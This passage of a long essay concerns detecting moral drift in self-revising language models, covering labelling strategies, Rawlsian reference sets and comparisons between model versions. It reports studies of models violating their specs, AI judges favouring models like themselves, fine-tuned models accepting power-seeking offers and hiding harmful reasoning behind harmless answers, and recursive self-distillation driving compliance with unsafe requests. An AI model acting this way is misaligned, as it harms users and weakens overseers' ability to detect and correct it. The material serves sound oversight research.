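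They used a support vector machine, an older statistical classifier, and two small neural networks of different designs. The tasks included telling positive reviews from negative ones and sorting questions by topic. The researchers hid the datasets' existing labels. Each model began with a small random set of labelled examples and then chose more, using uncertainty, committee disagreement or a version of the mutual information rule. The researchers then trained every model on the examples each of the others had chosen, and compared the results with training on random sets of the same size.

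Models trained on examples they had chosen themselves beat models trained on random examples in 60.9% of comparisons. When a different kind of model had chosen the examples, that fell to 37.5%. Most of the differences were small, but on customer reviews one of the neural networks reached 74.1% accuracy with random examples and 65.2% with the examples on which a committee of the other kind of network had disagreed most. Active selection did better at finding names of people, places and organisations in text, where it consistently beat random selection even when one model chose the examples used to train another.

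The study also raises a problem for a developer who has to choose a rule in advance. In 75% of the classification set-ups, at least one active rule beat random selection, but the winning rule varied. To learn which rule works on a new task, the developer needs a fairly large random sample for comparison, which uses up the labels that active learning was meant to save.

Successive versions of one language model resemble each other far more than a support vector machine resembles a neural network, so reusing selected cases may do less harm in a self-revising loop. Still, the uncertain pairs that Melikidze and colleagues selected did better, relative to random pairs, for a reward model than for fine-tuning, so the same selected data can suit one use and not another. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that human preferences are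 often collected through active learning and that reward models have to generalise from limited and possibly biased data. A random sample doesn't depend on which cases an earlier version was uncertain about, so a later version can train on it without inheriting the earlier one's blind spots.

### What random selection wastes

Supporters of targeted selection reply that most labels in a random sample go to cases nobody disputes, such as stealing from a friend (wrong) or skipping a party when ill (fine).

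A random sample may miss rare dilemmas. If only ten cases in a pool of 10,000 involve a copy of a dead relative's voice, a random sample of 200 has about an 18% chance of including any of them. Random sampling also favors questions that people ask often, and how often people ask a question is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong answer does. An error about what a nurse may do with leftover medicine could do more harm than a hundred errors about party invitations.

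Dasgupta gives the theoretical case for targeting in its most favourable form. Suppose that a single cutoff separates all the cases perfectly and that the developer wants an error rate of one in a million. Reaching that rate takes about a million random labels. An active learner needs only about 20, because it can repeatedly ask about the middle case and discard the half of the range that the answer rules out.

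Active learning saves less when no available rule fits all the labels. Let ν be the error rate of the best available rule and ε the extra error that the developer will tolerate. When ε is small compared with ν, the number of random labels needed grows in proportion to ν/ε². On some pools, the number an active learner needs grows at least in proportion to ν²/ε², so active learning can reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most about 1/ν, ignoring constants. If people disagree so much that even the best rule would differ from one person's answer 20% of the time, that factor is about five. This is still useful, but much smaller than the reduction from a million labels to 20. Contested moral questions are likely to have a high ν.

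People can also search for rare cases. In *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification*, Levonian and Lee simulated users who searched a collection by text to find examples for a classifier. Adding these searches to the early samples helped the classifier, especially when the relevant documents were rare, and didn't make it generalise worse. A developer could search the pool for "voice" and "recording" in the same way. However, this finds only the dilemmas that somebody has thought of. Levonian and Lee also found a trade-off between improving a classifier and getting an unbiased estimate of how well it performs.

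### Giving every case a known chance

A developer can sample doubtful cases more often and still get a fair estimate. Survey statisticians do this with *inclusion probabilities*, the known chances that particular cases enter the sample. *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning* describes the same idea in machine learning. A case's chance of selection depends on how useful its label would be, and the label is weighted in inverse proportion to that chance. If a case had a one in three chance of selection, its label counts three times.

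In the earlier invented pool of 10,000 cases, 180 of the 300 flips and 820 of the 9,700 agreed cases are errors. If the developer selects each flip with a 1 in 3 chance and each agreed case with a 1 in 97 chance, they get about 100 labels of each kind. The labeled flips include about 60 errors, and counting each one three times gives an estimate of 180. The labeled agreed cases include about eight errors, which count 97 times each and add roughly 800. The total is close to the true 1,000. The developer also gets about 68 errors to train on, compared with about 20 from a fully random draw of the same size.

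The drawback is a less steady estimate, since finding one more or one fewer error among the agreed cases moves the estimated error rate by about a percentage point. The developer must also set each case's probability of selection before seeing that case's label, though labels on other cases may guide the choice. Every probability must be above zero. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring cases gives most of the pool no chance of selection, and weighting the results afterwards cannot correct for that.

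Dasgupta and Hsu reach a similar compromise differently. Their method groups similar cases into clusters and draws cases at random within each. When nearly all the labels from a cluster agree, the method moves on and collects more labels from clusters where they are mixed. It can also split a mixed cluster into smaller ones, which may be more uniform.

Dasgupta and Hsu also describe how this can go wrong. Suppose two clusters are the same size, but 5% of the labels in one differ from the majority, while the labels in the other split evenly. The method will request about ten times as many labels from the evenly split cluster. If that cluster can't be divided into more uniform groups, those labels help little, whereas dividing the other cluster might have removed its remaining errors. They show that the result is still not much worse than the best available grouping. In ethics, though, an evenly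 split cluster may be a question on which people simply disagree, such as whether a son may keep his mother's diagnosis from his sister, and it could use up a large part of the labeling budget.

Selecting cases with known but unequal probabilities can substantially reduce the number of labels needed, at least outside ethics. For *Optimal Causal Annotations*, Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou (2025) worked with a nonprofit that helps homeless people to measure how much its street outreach improved their progress towards housing. Much of the evidence was in caseworkers' notes, which experts could read accurately but which were expensive to label. The researchers had experts label a random batch, used the results to estimate where outcomes were hardest to predict, and gave records of that kind a higher chance of selection in a second batch. Across simulated, retail and outreach data, this method needed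 43% to 91% fewer labels than random selection to reach an equally precise estimate.

They were estimating the average effect of an intervention, so the percentages may not carry over to a model's moral error rate. They also asked language models to read the notes. Models with 12 billion and 235 billion parameters both under-recorded the clients' progress, an error that can be found only by comparison with the experts' labels.

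## The case for asking humans about settled questions

Active learning selects cases where the model is uncertain, and random selection ignores uncertainty. Supporters of a third approach choose cases where people hold firm judgments, such as a carer stealing from a patient. They argue that these judgments make the best reference points and that a developer should check every version of the model against them.

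Asking people about settled questions is nearly the reverse of active learning, but not exactly, because the model's uncertainty can differ from people's. Suppose 95% of people think it unacceptable for a carer to take cash from a patient's purse, but version 4 of the model now gives "acceptable" a probability of 97%. An active learner would skip the case because the model is confident. Yet if a person answers "not acceptable", which the model gave a 3% probability, the label provides −log₂ 0.03, or about 5 bits, of information.

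### Judgments that people hold firmly

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls set out which moral judgments deserve this kind of trust. He wanted to test principles for settling conflicts of interest against the *considered judgments* of competent people, meaning people of ordinary intelligence and knowledge who listen to reasons, know their own biases and can imagine what other people's interests mean to those people. Rawls refused to define competence by the conclusions people reach, because their agreement with a principle would then be no evidence for it.

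A considered judgment has to meet seven conditions. The right-hand column below translates each condition into a rule for collecting human labels, though the rules are not Rawls's own.

| Condition in 1951 | Counterpart when collecting labels |
|---|---|
| The judge won't suffer for deciding one way or the other | Pay doesn't depend on the answer |
| The judge doesn't stand to gain | Nobody with a stake in the model's success takes part |
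| The conflict is real, and preferably not especially difficult and likely to arise in ordinary life | Cases come from everyday situations that people have faced |
| The judge has looked carefully into the facts and heard all sides | Each case states the relevant facts and each person's view |
| The judge feels certain | Judges rate how sure they are |
| Competent judges elsewhere and at other times agree | Several people judge each case, and others judge it again later |
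| The judge isn't consciously applying an ethical principle | Judges don't see the developer's written principles |

The last condition is important for a self-revising model. Rawls included it because people can't honestly test a principle with judgments they reached by applying it. If a model scores its own answers against a written principle and the judges consult the same text, their agreement shows little beyond the fact that both used that text.

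He defends the certainty condition because it seems more useful to study judgments that feel correct than ones that seem confused even to the people who make them. Twenty years later, in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) made the exclusion explicit. He wrote that we can discard judgments "made with hesitation, or in which we have little confidence", along with those we make when upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain. He left the sentence unchanged in the revised edition (1999).

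In the later book, Rawls also calls some firm judgments "provisional fixed points" that a theory of justice has to fit. His examples are the judgments that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. People are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth and authority, and there he hopes the theory will guide their judgment.

A developer can likewise start from the clear cases. If a model's rule conflicts with people's answers to an obvious case, the rule is probably wrong. If it conflicts with their hesitant answers about a nurse who gives away medicine her hospital is about to destroy, either the rule or the answers could be wrong, and one more label won't show which.

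Rawls was choosing evidence for a theory, though, and had no labelling budget to divide. He also says in his 1971 book that, for its purposes, only the views of the author and the reader count. His 1951 paper is closer to a developer's situation because it requires agreement across many judges.

### A warning from the courts

Lawyers have a saying that hard cases make bad law. In common-law systems, judges make general rules while deciding particular disputes, and a judge moved by one unusual hardship may announce a rule that works badly for everyone else. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer extends the worry to ordinary cases, which he thinks can also distort a rule if they are unrepresentative of the cases it will govern.

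His argument draws on experimental psychology. People overestimate how common an event is when an example comes easily to mind, and they rely too much on the first example they meet, even when they know about this tendency. A judge must resolve one vivid case, so she is likely to expect future disputes to resemble it more than they will, and to choose the rule that gives the right result in this one.

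Schauer's examples include *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the US Supreme Court made it very hard for public officials to win libel suits. The official in the case was using the courts against supporters of the civil rights movement. Schauer doubts that the Court would have adopted the same rule if asked for a general rule about libel, though he doesn't claim that the rule was wrong. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Court set a standard for expert witnesses while considering an expert who blamed a manufacturing defect for the failure of a tyre that was bald and had been badly repaired more than once. The Court had no serious data on how many experts were that bad.

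Defenders of the common law answer that later cases correct such mistakes. Schauer doubts this for two reasons. First, people mostly appeal when both sides have a chance of winning, so if an early ruling makes the wrong answer look clear, the losing side tends to give up and the courts rarely see the question again. Second, a court that sees mainly a rule's failures may abandon a rule that is right 99% of the time.

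Both points apply to a model that revises itself. An active learner, like an appeal court, receives mainly evenly balanced cases. A developer who looks only at disputed cases may conclude that a sound rule needs fixing.

Training on hard dilemmas might cause similar damage. Suppose a developer buys 200 labels on cases of painful secrets, such as a diagnosis withheld until after a wedding, and people excuse the concealment in most of them. The next version of the model may learn that hiding a fact is acceptable whenever the truth would upset someone. It could then excuse a man who hides his gambling debts from his wife.

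The comparison is weaker in other ways. Schauer describes a person dwelling on one case, whereas a model trains on thousands at a time and can go wrong without a vivid example. A court also states its rule in words and binds later courts to it, while further training can overwrite what a model has learned. Schauer's remedy is for courts to see many cases before making a rule. Batch training does this automatically, but a larger batch doesn't help if every case in it is hard.

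Schauer says his legal examples show only that the distortion can occur, and he admits that vivid cases also sway legislators. *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply to Schauer, finds his account of the risks very persuasive but his overall judgment of the common law possibly too harsh. Schauer offers no evidence about machine learning. The closest result, from Melikidze and colleagues' work on uncertain pairs, concerns general helpfulness.

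Schauer's argument supports using settled questions as a test, to check whether what a model learned from hard cases has made its answers to ordinary ones worse. It doesn't favour them as training material, because obvious cases are as unrepresentative as agonising ones, and a model trained only on obvious cases might learn that moral questions are always simple. If Schauer is right, training should use a typical mixture of cases.

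### From firm judgments to a procedure

A *reference set* is a fixed list of cases with human labels that the developer puts to every version unchanged. Under this approach, the list contains only cases on which people strongly agree. Kaplan's drift instrument follows a similar idea, since it uses items that no reasonable reviewer would dispute. The developer builds and uses the list as follows:

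1. Collect everyday cases from many parts of life, such as money, family, work, privacy and care of the sick.
2. Have 20 people judge each case under the conditions in the table above, and keep it if at least 19 agree and nearly all feel sure.
3. Have a new panel judge the surviving cases some months later, and drop any that now fall short.
4. Keep the list out of the training data, and put it to each version several times to separate real changes from noise.
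5. Send any real flip on the list to people before all other flips.

The second panel is meant to remove cases that passed by luck. If 80% of people hold a view, there is about a 7% chance that at least 19 of 20 randomly chosen judges will share it. A developer who starts with a thousand such cases would wrongly admit about 70 after one panel and about five after two. People also change some of their answers on reflection, and the second panel can only partly address that problem.

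The fifth step needs a way to rank flips outside the list as well. If the developer has earlier human labels for a case, a simple score is

S(x) = F(x) · b(x)

where F(x) is the flip score introduced earlier and b(x) is the share of earlier judges who gave the same answer as the *old* version. Suppose version 4 now accepts the theft from the patient's purse, which 20 of 20 judges had rejected, and now rejects the son's silence about the diagnosis, which 11 of 20 had accepted. The theft scores 1.00 and the silence 0.55, so the theft goes to people first. For a case without earlier labels, the developer can borrow b(x) from the most similar labelled cases, although similar wording doesn't guarantee moral similarity.

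A fresh human label is needed when a revised model changes its answer on a settled case, because the change can have several causes. If people repeat their old answer, the model has probably got worse, and the developer should correct it with other cases of the same kind so that the original remains usable as a test. If people are now divided, the case no longer belongs on the list of settled cases. If most people now agree with the model's new answer, the old label is out of date.

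Like active learning, this rule looks for cases where versions of the model disagree, but it gives priority to those where the human answer is easiest to predict. Singhal and colleagues' filter for ambiguous comparisons is partly similar, but they measured ambiguity by the models' uncertainty, while a reference set uses people's uncertainty.

### Firm judgments that were wrong

Fresh human labels can't correct a moral mistake that the new judges share with the old ones. Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967, and a panel of judges in 1950 might well have agreed, with little hesitation, that it was wrong. If a model had changed its verdict to "acceptable", the procedure would have put that case at the top of the queue. The new judges would have confirmed the old answer, and the developer would have trained the model to undo the improvement.

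The philosopher Peter Singer raised the general objection in 1974, asking why our intuitive moral judgments should count as data for a theory when they may be left over from abandoned religions, distorted attitudes to sex, or customs that once helped a group survive. In 2005 he added evidence from psychology and evolutionary theory. Many people would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, but would refuse to push someone off a footbridge to save five. Singer suspects that the refusal reflects an emotional response to close-up violence, inherited from ancestors who lived in small groups, and that it tells us little about right and wrong.

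Rawls had already distinguished the feeling of certainty, which he called *certitude*, from certainty proper, which depends on how well the evidence supports a claim. His conditions require only the feeling. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defends him by arguing that he relies on a consensus among competent judges, not on intuitions as such, and that any method must appeal to a moral consensus somewhere. This is a fair answer to the complaint that Rawls trusted private hunches, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the 1950 panel, whose members did agree.

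A better reply is that firm judgments are only a starting point. In Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, a person moves back and forth between judgments and principles, revising either one until they fit. Rawls writes that even the judgments we take as fixed points are open to revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry notes that supporters of the method therefore needn't explain how any special class of moral beliefs could be justified directly.

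How much revision to expect depends on what the person considers. In the narrow version, they consider only principles that already roughly match their judgments, and they end up with a tidier form of what they believed before. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them, and their views may change radically. Norman Daniels developed the wide version in 1979 as a search for coherence among judgments, principles and background theories, such as those about persons or how societies work. *Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance* follows him in arguing that the charges of subjectivism and ethnocentrism hold only against the narrow version.

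A reference set on its own is closer to the narrow version, and a rather rigid form of it. To widen it, the developer needs a way for arguments to change the judgments in the set. Rawls's 1951 paper suggests letting a principle override a considered judgment when, on reflection, the judgment seems mistaken and the principle does not. He adds that it is desirable, but not essential, to explain the mistake, for example by a false factual belief or a narrow bias. In his example, people often blame others for traits those others could not have changed, and often withdraw the blame when someone points this out.

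When judges confirm an old verdict but someone has a serious argument against it, the developer could present the arguments on both sides to a second panel. If agreement falls below the threshold, the case leaves the list. The 1950 panel might have learned that its view depended on false beliefs about mental illness. This works only if someone makes the argument and the panel listens. The arguments should also come from people, not the model under test, because a persuasive model could talk judges out of sound convictions as easily as out of prejudices.

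Another objection is that discarding hesitant judgments at the outset is arbitrary. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that many modest convictions can together outweigh one strong conviction, so every judgment should count, with whatever weight the person gives it. A developer following this approach would weight cases by the strength of human agreement, giving a 60–40 case a small weight instead of none. That suits training better than detecting drift, because a model that switches to the minority view on a 60–40 case hasn't clearly gone wrong.

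### Rules that agree on every ordinary case

The philosopher Frances Kamm builds much of her work on invented cases, many of them strange, because ordinary cases combine features that might matter separately. In an ordinary theft, for example, the thief takes something without the owner's permission and the owner loses it. A model might have learned that taking is wrong because the owner loses something, or because the owner didn't consent. Shoplifting, picking pockets and stealing from a patient's purse are wrong under both rules, so both would score perfectly on a list of 500 ordinary thefts.

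The rules give different answers in the nurse's case. The hospital is about to destroy the medicine, so it loses nothing, but it hasn't given permission. If successive versions of the model drifted from one rule to the other, the developer would find out only from cases like this.

Rawls's early conditions make the problem worse, since in 1951 he excluded hypothetical cases. Taken literally, this would rule out most of the short invented stories on which developers now test models. He wanted people to judge problems they knew and had time to think about. The passage in *A Theory of Justice* about discarding judgments doesn't repeat the ban. Even in 1951, Rawls gave difficult cases a role at a later stage. He counted it in favour of a principle if it could resolve a long-standing perplexity, such as the problem of punishment, to the satisfaction of nearly all competent judges.

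People can be sure about unusual cases, though. In a familiar philosophical example, a surgeon could kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. Few readers have faced anything like this, yet most are sure that the surgeon must not do it, and their answer is evidence against the rule that one should always save the most lives. A developer could write variants of each ordinary case on the list, changing one feature at a time, and admit those that pass the same two panels. The medicine case would probably fail, because people are likely to disagree about it. The developer would then need some other design to check the rule that the model applies there.

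## Does moral drift show up as disagreement or doubt?

Rules that look for changed or uncertain cases can catch moral drift only if the drift shows up in the model's own answers. It could show up as disagreement, meaning that two models or two versions answer a case differently, or as doubt, meaning that one version's probabilities are close to 50–50 or its verdict varies when a developer repeats the question. Without a direct test on a self-revising model, the evidence comes from comparisons between different models, from safety tests, and from one study of a model that learned to argue about moral dilemmas by judging its own arguments.

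### Where disagreement marks a fault

Some developers train their models to follow a document describing how they should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. To find out where such documents fail, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, built scenarios that force a choice between two values. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write a request for each pair that puts the two values in conflict. In one, the user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. The researchers added variants in which the user strongly favors one of the values, and ended up with more than 410,000 scenarios.

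Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario, an AI model wrote a scale of possible answers that ran from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and then the researchers used the scale to score the twelve real answers. The disagreement score for scenario x among a set of models M is

D(x, M) = max(SD₁, SD₂)

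where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the first and second value. The researchers treated a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement, because at least two models must then stand three or more points apart.

Three AI judges checked each answer from the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec, and a majority decided whether the answer complied. All five models failed in 1.1% of 1,000 random scenarios and in 5.1% of 1,000 scenarios on which they disagreed strongly. This rate was 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement and 9.7% at the highest.

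If five models give very different answers, we would expect at least one answer to be acceptable. Since all five failed, the fault may lie in the document, and Zhang and colleagues did find principles in it that contradict each other or allow several readings. A developer whose model scores itself against a written principle could likewise use disagreement to find where the principle gives no clear guidance.

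Disagreement is a much weaker guide to how many failures exist in total. Suppose a pool has 1,000 cases with high disagreement and 9,000 with low disagreement, and the two failure rates above apply. The high-disagreement cases would contain 97 failures and the low-disagreement cases 63. A developer who checked only the high-disagreement cases would find failures far more quickly than by random selection, but would miss about 40% of all failures.

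The failure rates are uncertain. Any two of the AI judges agreed about 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Counting a single judge's objection as a failure raised the rate at the highest level of disagreement from 9.7% to 49.4%. The study also compared different models at one point in time. Successive versions of one model have far more in common, so they may agree on more of the cases they get wrong.

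### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

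One pair of models in the data resembles two versions of the same one. A Llama model that handles images appears to build on an earlier text-only Llama model. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

Voting doesn't remove errors of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so some model gave the right answer in about nine in ten of the cases the majority got wrong. A developer who asked a person about every case with even one dissenting vote would have caught those errors, but would also have had to check many answers that the majority got right. A committee made up of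 copies of version 4 would produce far fewer dissenting votes.

With only two possible verdicts, two models that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is whether they are wrong about the same cases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure for this, *error consistency*:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

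Here c_obs is the share of cases that both models get right or both get wrong. The share expected by chance is c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. A value of 0 means the errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they overlap completely.

In the earlier invented pool of 10,000 cases and 300 flips, version 3 is right on 90.6% of cases and version 4 on 90%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 1,750 cases and share only 94 errors. They actually disagree on 300 and share 820 errors, which gives a k of 0.83. Comparing the versions therefore exposes only 180 of version 4's 1,000 errors, rather than the roughly 900 it would expose if the errors were independent.

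Goel and colleagues extended the measure to include the models' probabilities, and found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that AI judges favour models whose errors resemble their own. A large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A developer who replaces human judges with another AI model may therefore get labels that contain the same errors as the model being judged.

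All of these studies used questions with accepted answers, and none concerned ethics. Still, each version of a self-revising model is built from the previous one and shares its original training data, so successive versions probably share moral errors too.

### Steadier answers that are no better

Doubt would be a poor sign of drift if training could remove it without improving the verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) report something close to this in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, whose experiment resembles the self-revising loop more than most. They drew 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that, as encoded, no dilemma had an action that satisfied both duties. They then gave a Gemma model with about 4 billion parameters each dilemma and one of five ethical theories to argue from.

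The model wrote eight arguments each time, compared them in pairs and picked the better one in each pair. The researchers trained it to produce more arguments like the ones it picked. Because the same model wrote and judged the arguments, its judging changed along with its writing.

The training made the model's choices steadier. On 680 ambiguous scenarios, swapping the order of the two options changed the original model's choice 14.3% of the time and the trained model's choice 6.6% of the time. The researchers call this a *presentation flip*. It shows instability within one version of the model, unlike a flip between two versions. The trained model also hedged less when giving everyday advice, with indirect replies falling from 25.5% to 6.2%.

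The model's choices became steadier, but its judgment didn't improve. It sided with the person telling the story, whichever side they were on, about as often as before (44.0%, against 45.3%). It accepted a user's framing of a problem more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%) and chose the right moral for a fable from five options less often (53.4%, down from 56.5%). Two further training runs, each with one change to the method, also made choices steadier without improving judgment.

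Stability was easy to achieve even without training. When the researchers put four carefully chosen examples in the original model's prompt, presentation flips fell to 2.1%, but the model accepted the user's framing 29% of the time.

A rule that sends unstable cases to people would have sent fewer than half as many after the training, even though the model needed at least as much checking. Comparing the two versions' answers would have worked better here. If accuracy on a fixed set of fables falls by 3.1 percentage points, the answers to at least 3.1% of the fables must have changed from right to wrong, and the comparison would show each of those changes.

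The experiment is limited because it used one small model and one training run for each set-up, the loss on fables was modest, and finding a fable's moral tests reading as well as moral judgment. The doubt also didn't disappear on every task. When the trained model compared pairs of arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%. A developer measuring instability on that task would have concluded that the model had become less sure of itself.

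### A shift that did not reach the answers

Comparing answers can also fail. To test his drift instrument, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason step by step before answering, on 6,000 medical questions with answers, replacing a different share of the good answers with subtly harmful ones in each training set. He then asked the resulting models questions that offered them more resources, access or influence than a task required, and counted how often they declined.

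The first two rows of the table give the change in that rate, in percentage points, compared with a model he fine-tuned only on good advice. The last row gives the model's internal activity along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift at the highest dose.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
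| Change with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the answers showed no detectable change until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced a steady decline. In a separate run with 75% harmful data, a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning were enough to reduce the shift from 21 points to 5.

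Kaplan found that in under 2% of replies, the model reasoned its way to a harmful conclusion and then gave a harmless answer. He suggests that the training examples may have changed mainly how the model answers directly, because they contained no reasoning, but he has not tested this explanation.

Moral drift can matter even when the answers that follow reasoning stay acceptable, because operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save money, and the shift would then reach users. A developer can guard against this by testing each version on the pool both with and without reasoning.

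Reading the model's internal state is less straightforward. Fine-tuning on good advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, yet the model trained only on good advice behaved no worse. A raised reading shows that something has changed, but a developer has to compare it with the effect of harmless training to tell whether the change is bad.

Kaplan used small models and deliberately harmful data, and his questions were about the model's own conduct. Nobody has shown that a model training on its own moral verdicts develops this kind of gap between its two modes.

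### False alarms and the null test

Two versions can also disagree when nothing important has changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how often this happens with their Reddit dilemmas, which the models sorted into five categories of blame. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* adds figures from 100 scenarios that one researcher wrote and put to five newer models. The table shows how often the verdict changed in each study.

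| What changed | Reddit dilemmas | 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 4–13% | 0–7% |
| Minor details or wording | 7.5% | 0–10% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% | not tested |
| The format of the instructions | 32.4% | not tested |
| Reasoning switched on | not tested | 1–9% |

The ranges show differences between models. The paraphrase test in the second set used only ten pairs of scenarios, so one changed verdict counts as 10%.

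The instruction changes included asking for the explanation before the verdict and moving the instructions to the system prompt. If a developer alters the prompt format between versions 3 and 4, about a third of the verdicts might change without any moral drift, so the developer has to keep the wording, settings and reasoning mode the same for both.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that altering a case's text was more likely to change a model's verdict if the model contradicted itself on that case, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model. Doubt therefore does identify fragile verdicts. Those verdicts were concentrated in ambiguous cases, especially ones where nobody was clearly at fault, so people may also disagree about many of them.

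The form of the answer can have a large effect by itself. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials with 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He varied whether the question asked if the model approved or opposed an action, which answer came first, and which words or labels stood for the answers. All 23 configurations he tested had at least one measurable bias. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned heavily towards the word "no" and the answer printed last.

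Asking each question both ways cancels this kind of bias. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses an action when the question is whether it approves, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the action, by answering "no", when the question is whether it opposes. Huang separates the model's stance z from the pull b of the answer word:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Suppose p₊ and p₋ are 0.60 and 0.50 for version 3, and 0.40 and 0.70 for version 4. A developer who asks only "Do you approve?" sees the verdict change from yes to no. But z is 0.10 for both versions, so the stance hasn't changed; only b has, from 0.10 to −0.30.

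To deal with the noise from simply asking again, a developer can apply Kaplan's null test, the comparison of a version with itself, to flips. The procedure has three steps:

1. Put the whole pool to version 3 twice, with identical wording and settings, and count the cases on which its two verdicts differ. Do the same with version 4.
2. Put the pool once to each version and count the flips between them.
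3. Subtract the average of the two counts in step 1 from the count in step 2.

A little algebra shows what the result means. If a version answers "acceptable" with probability p, two separate answers from it differ with probability 2p(1 − p). An answer from version 3 and one from version 4 differ with probability p₃(1 − p₄) + p₄(1 − p₃). Subtracting the average of the two versions' own rates leaves

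(p₃ − p₄)²

for each case. If a case moves from 0.6 to 0.4, the two versions' answers differ 52% of the time, but each version differs from itself 48% of the time. A single flip on such a case therefore says almost nothing, and a developer who wants to know whether that case has changed has to ask many times. Each version needs its own null test because training can make a model steadier, as it did in the Gemma experiment.

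Kaplan applies the test to overall rates, where the expected difference between two samples is zero. Across 40 set-ups, the rate at which a model declined extra resources typically differed by about 3 points between its two samples, and the average difference was 0.6 points. The difference looked statistically significant in two of the 40 set-ups, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

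The null test can't detect a bias towards the word "no", since the bias affects both samples equally. Kaplan also found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so developers should run the versions they compare on the same machine.

### Slow drift and a frozen version

Comparing neighbouring versions of a model can miss drift that builds up over many rounds. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) show how far repeated small updates can change a model. In their most damaging set-up, the current model answers a request when given a short extra cue, then learns to give the same answer without it. Each updated model repeats the process, for many rounds.

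The researchers trained the models on 20 harmful requests that they had originally refused or answered safely, with the word "Excellent" as the cue. On a separate benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model. With the cue "Do not help with my request", the models did not become more harmful.

Training on harmless prompts caused the failure when an algorithm had picked them for that purpose, but not when they were chosen at random. Replacing the cue with feedback from a simulated user who praised the model's refusals raised compliance in Qwen3 14B to as much as 64%.

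These numbers are close to a worst case. The researchers report results from the stage of training where validation tests showed the most harm, excluding models that had started to produce nonsense, and the training set was very narrow. Complying with a dangerous request also isn't the same as giving a moral verdict. But they found that the gap between the current model's probabilities and the starting model's grew as training went on, mostly in the first few words of an answer. A developer can make the same comparison by keeping a frozen copy of an early version and running every new pool of cases through it.

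The formula from the null test shows why this helps. In an invented example, a group has 1,000 cases about keeping a relative's secret, which most people consider acceptable. Version 1 answers "acceptable" with probability 0.80 on each case, and the probability falls by 0.03 with every new version. The table gives the expected number of flips beyond what the null test predicts.

| Version | Probability of "acceptable" | Excess flips against the previous version | Excess flips against version 1 |
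|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 23 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 203 |
| 21 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 360 |

Chance alone can change these counts by about 20, so comparing each version with the previous one never reveals the drift. Comparing with version 1 shows it clearly at around version 11, because the excess grows with the square of the distance from version 1.

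A developer could also count how many of the 1,000 answers are "acceptable". That total falls by about 30 per version. The drop is easier to notice than one extra flip, but it is still less than twice the chance variation of about 18. If another group of cases drifted the other way, the two changes would cancel in the total.

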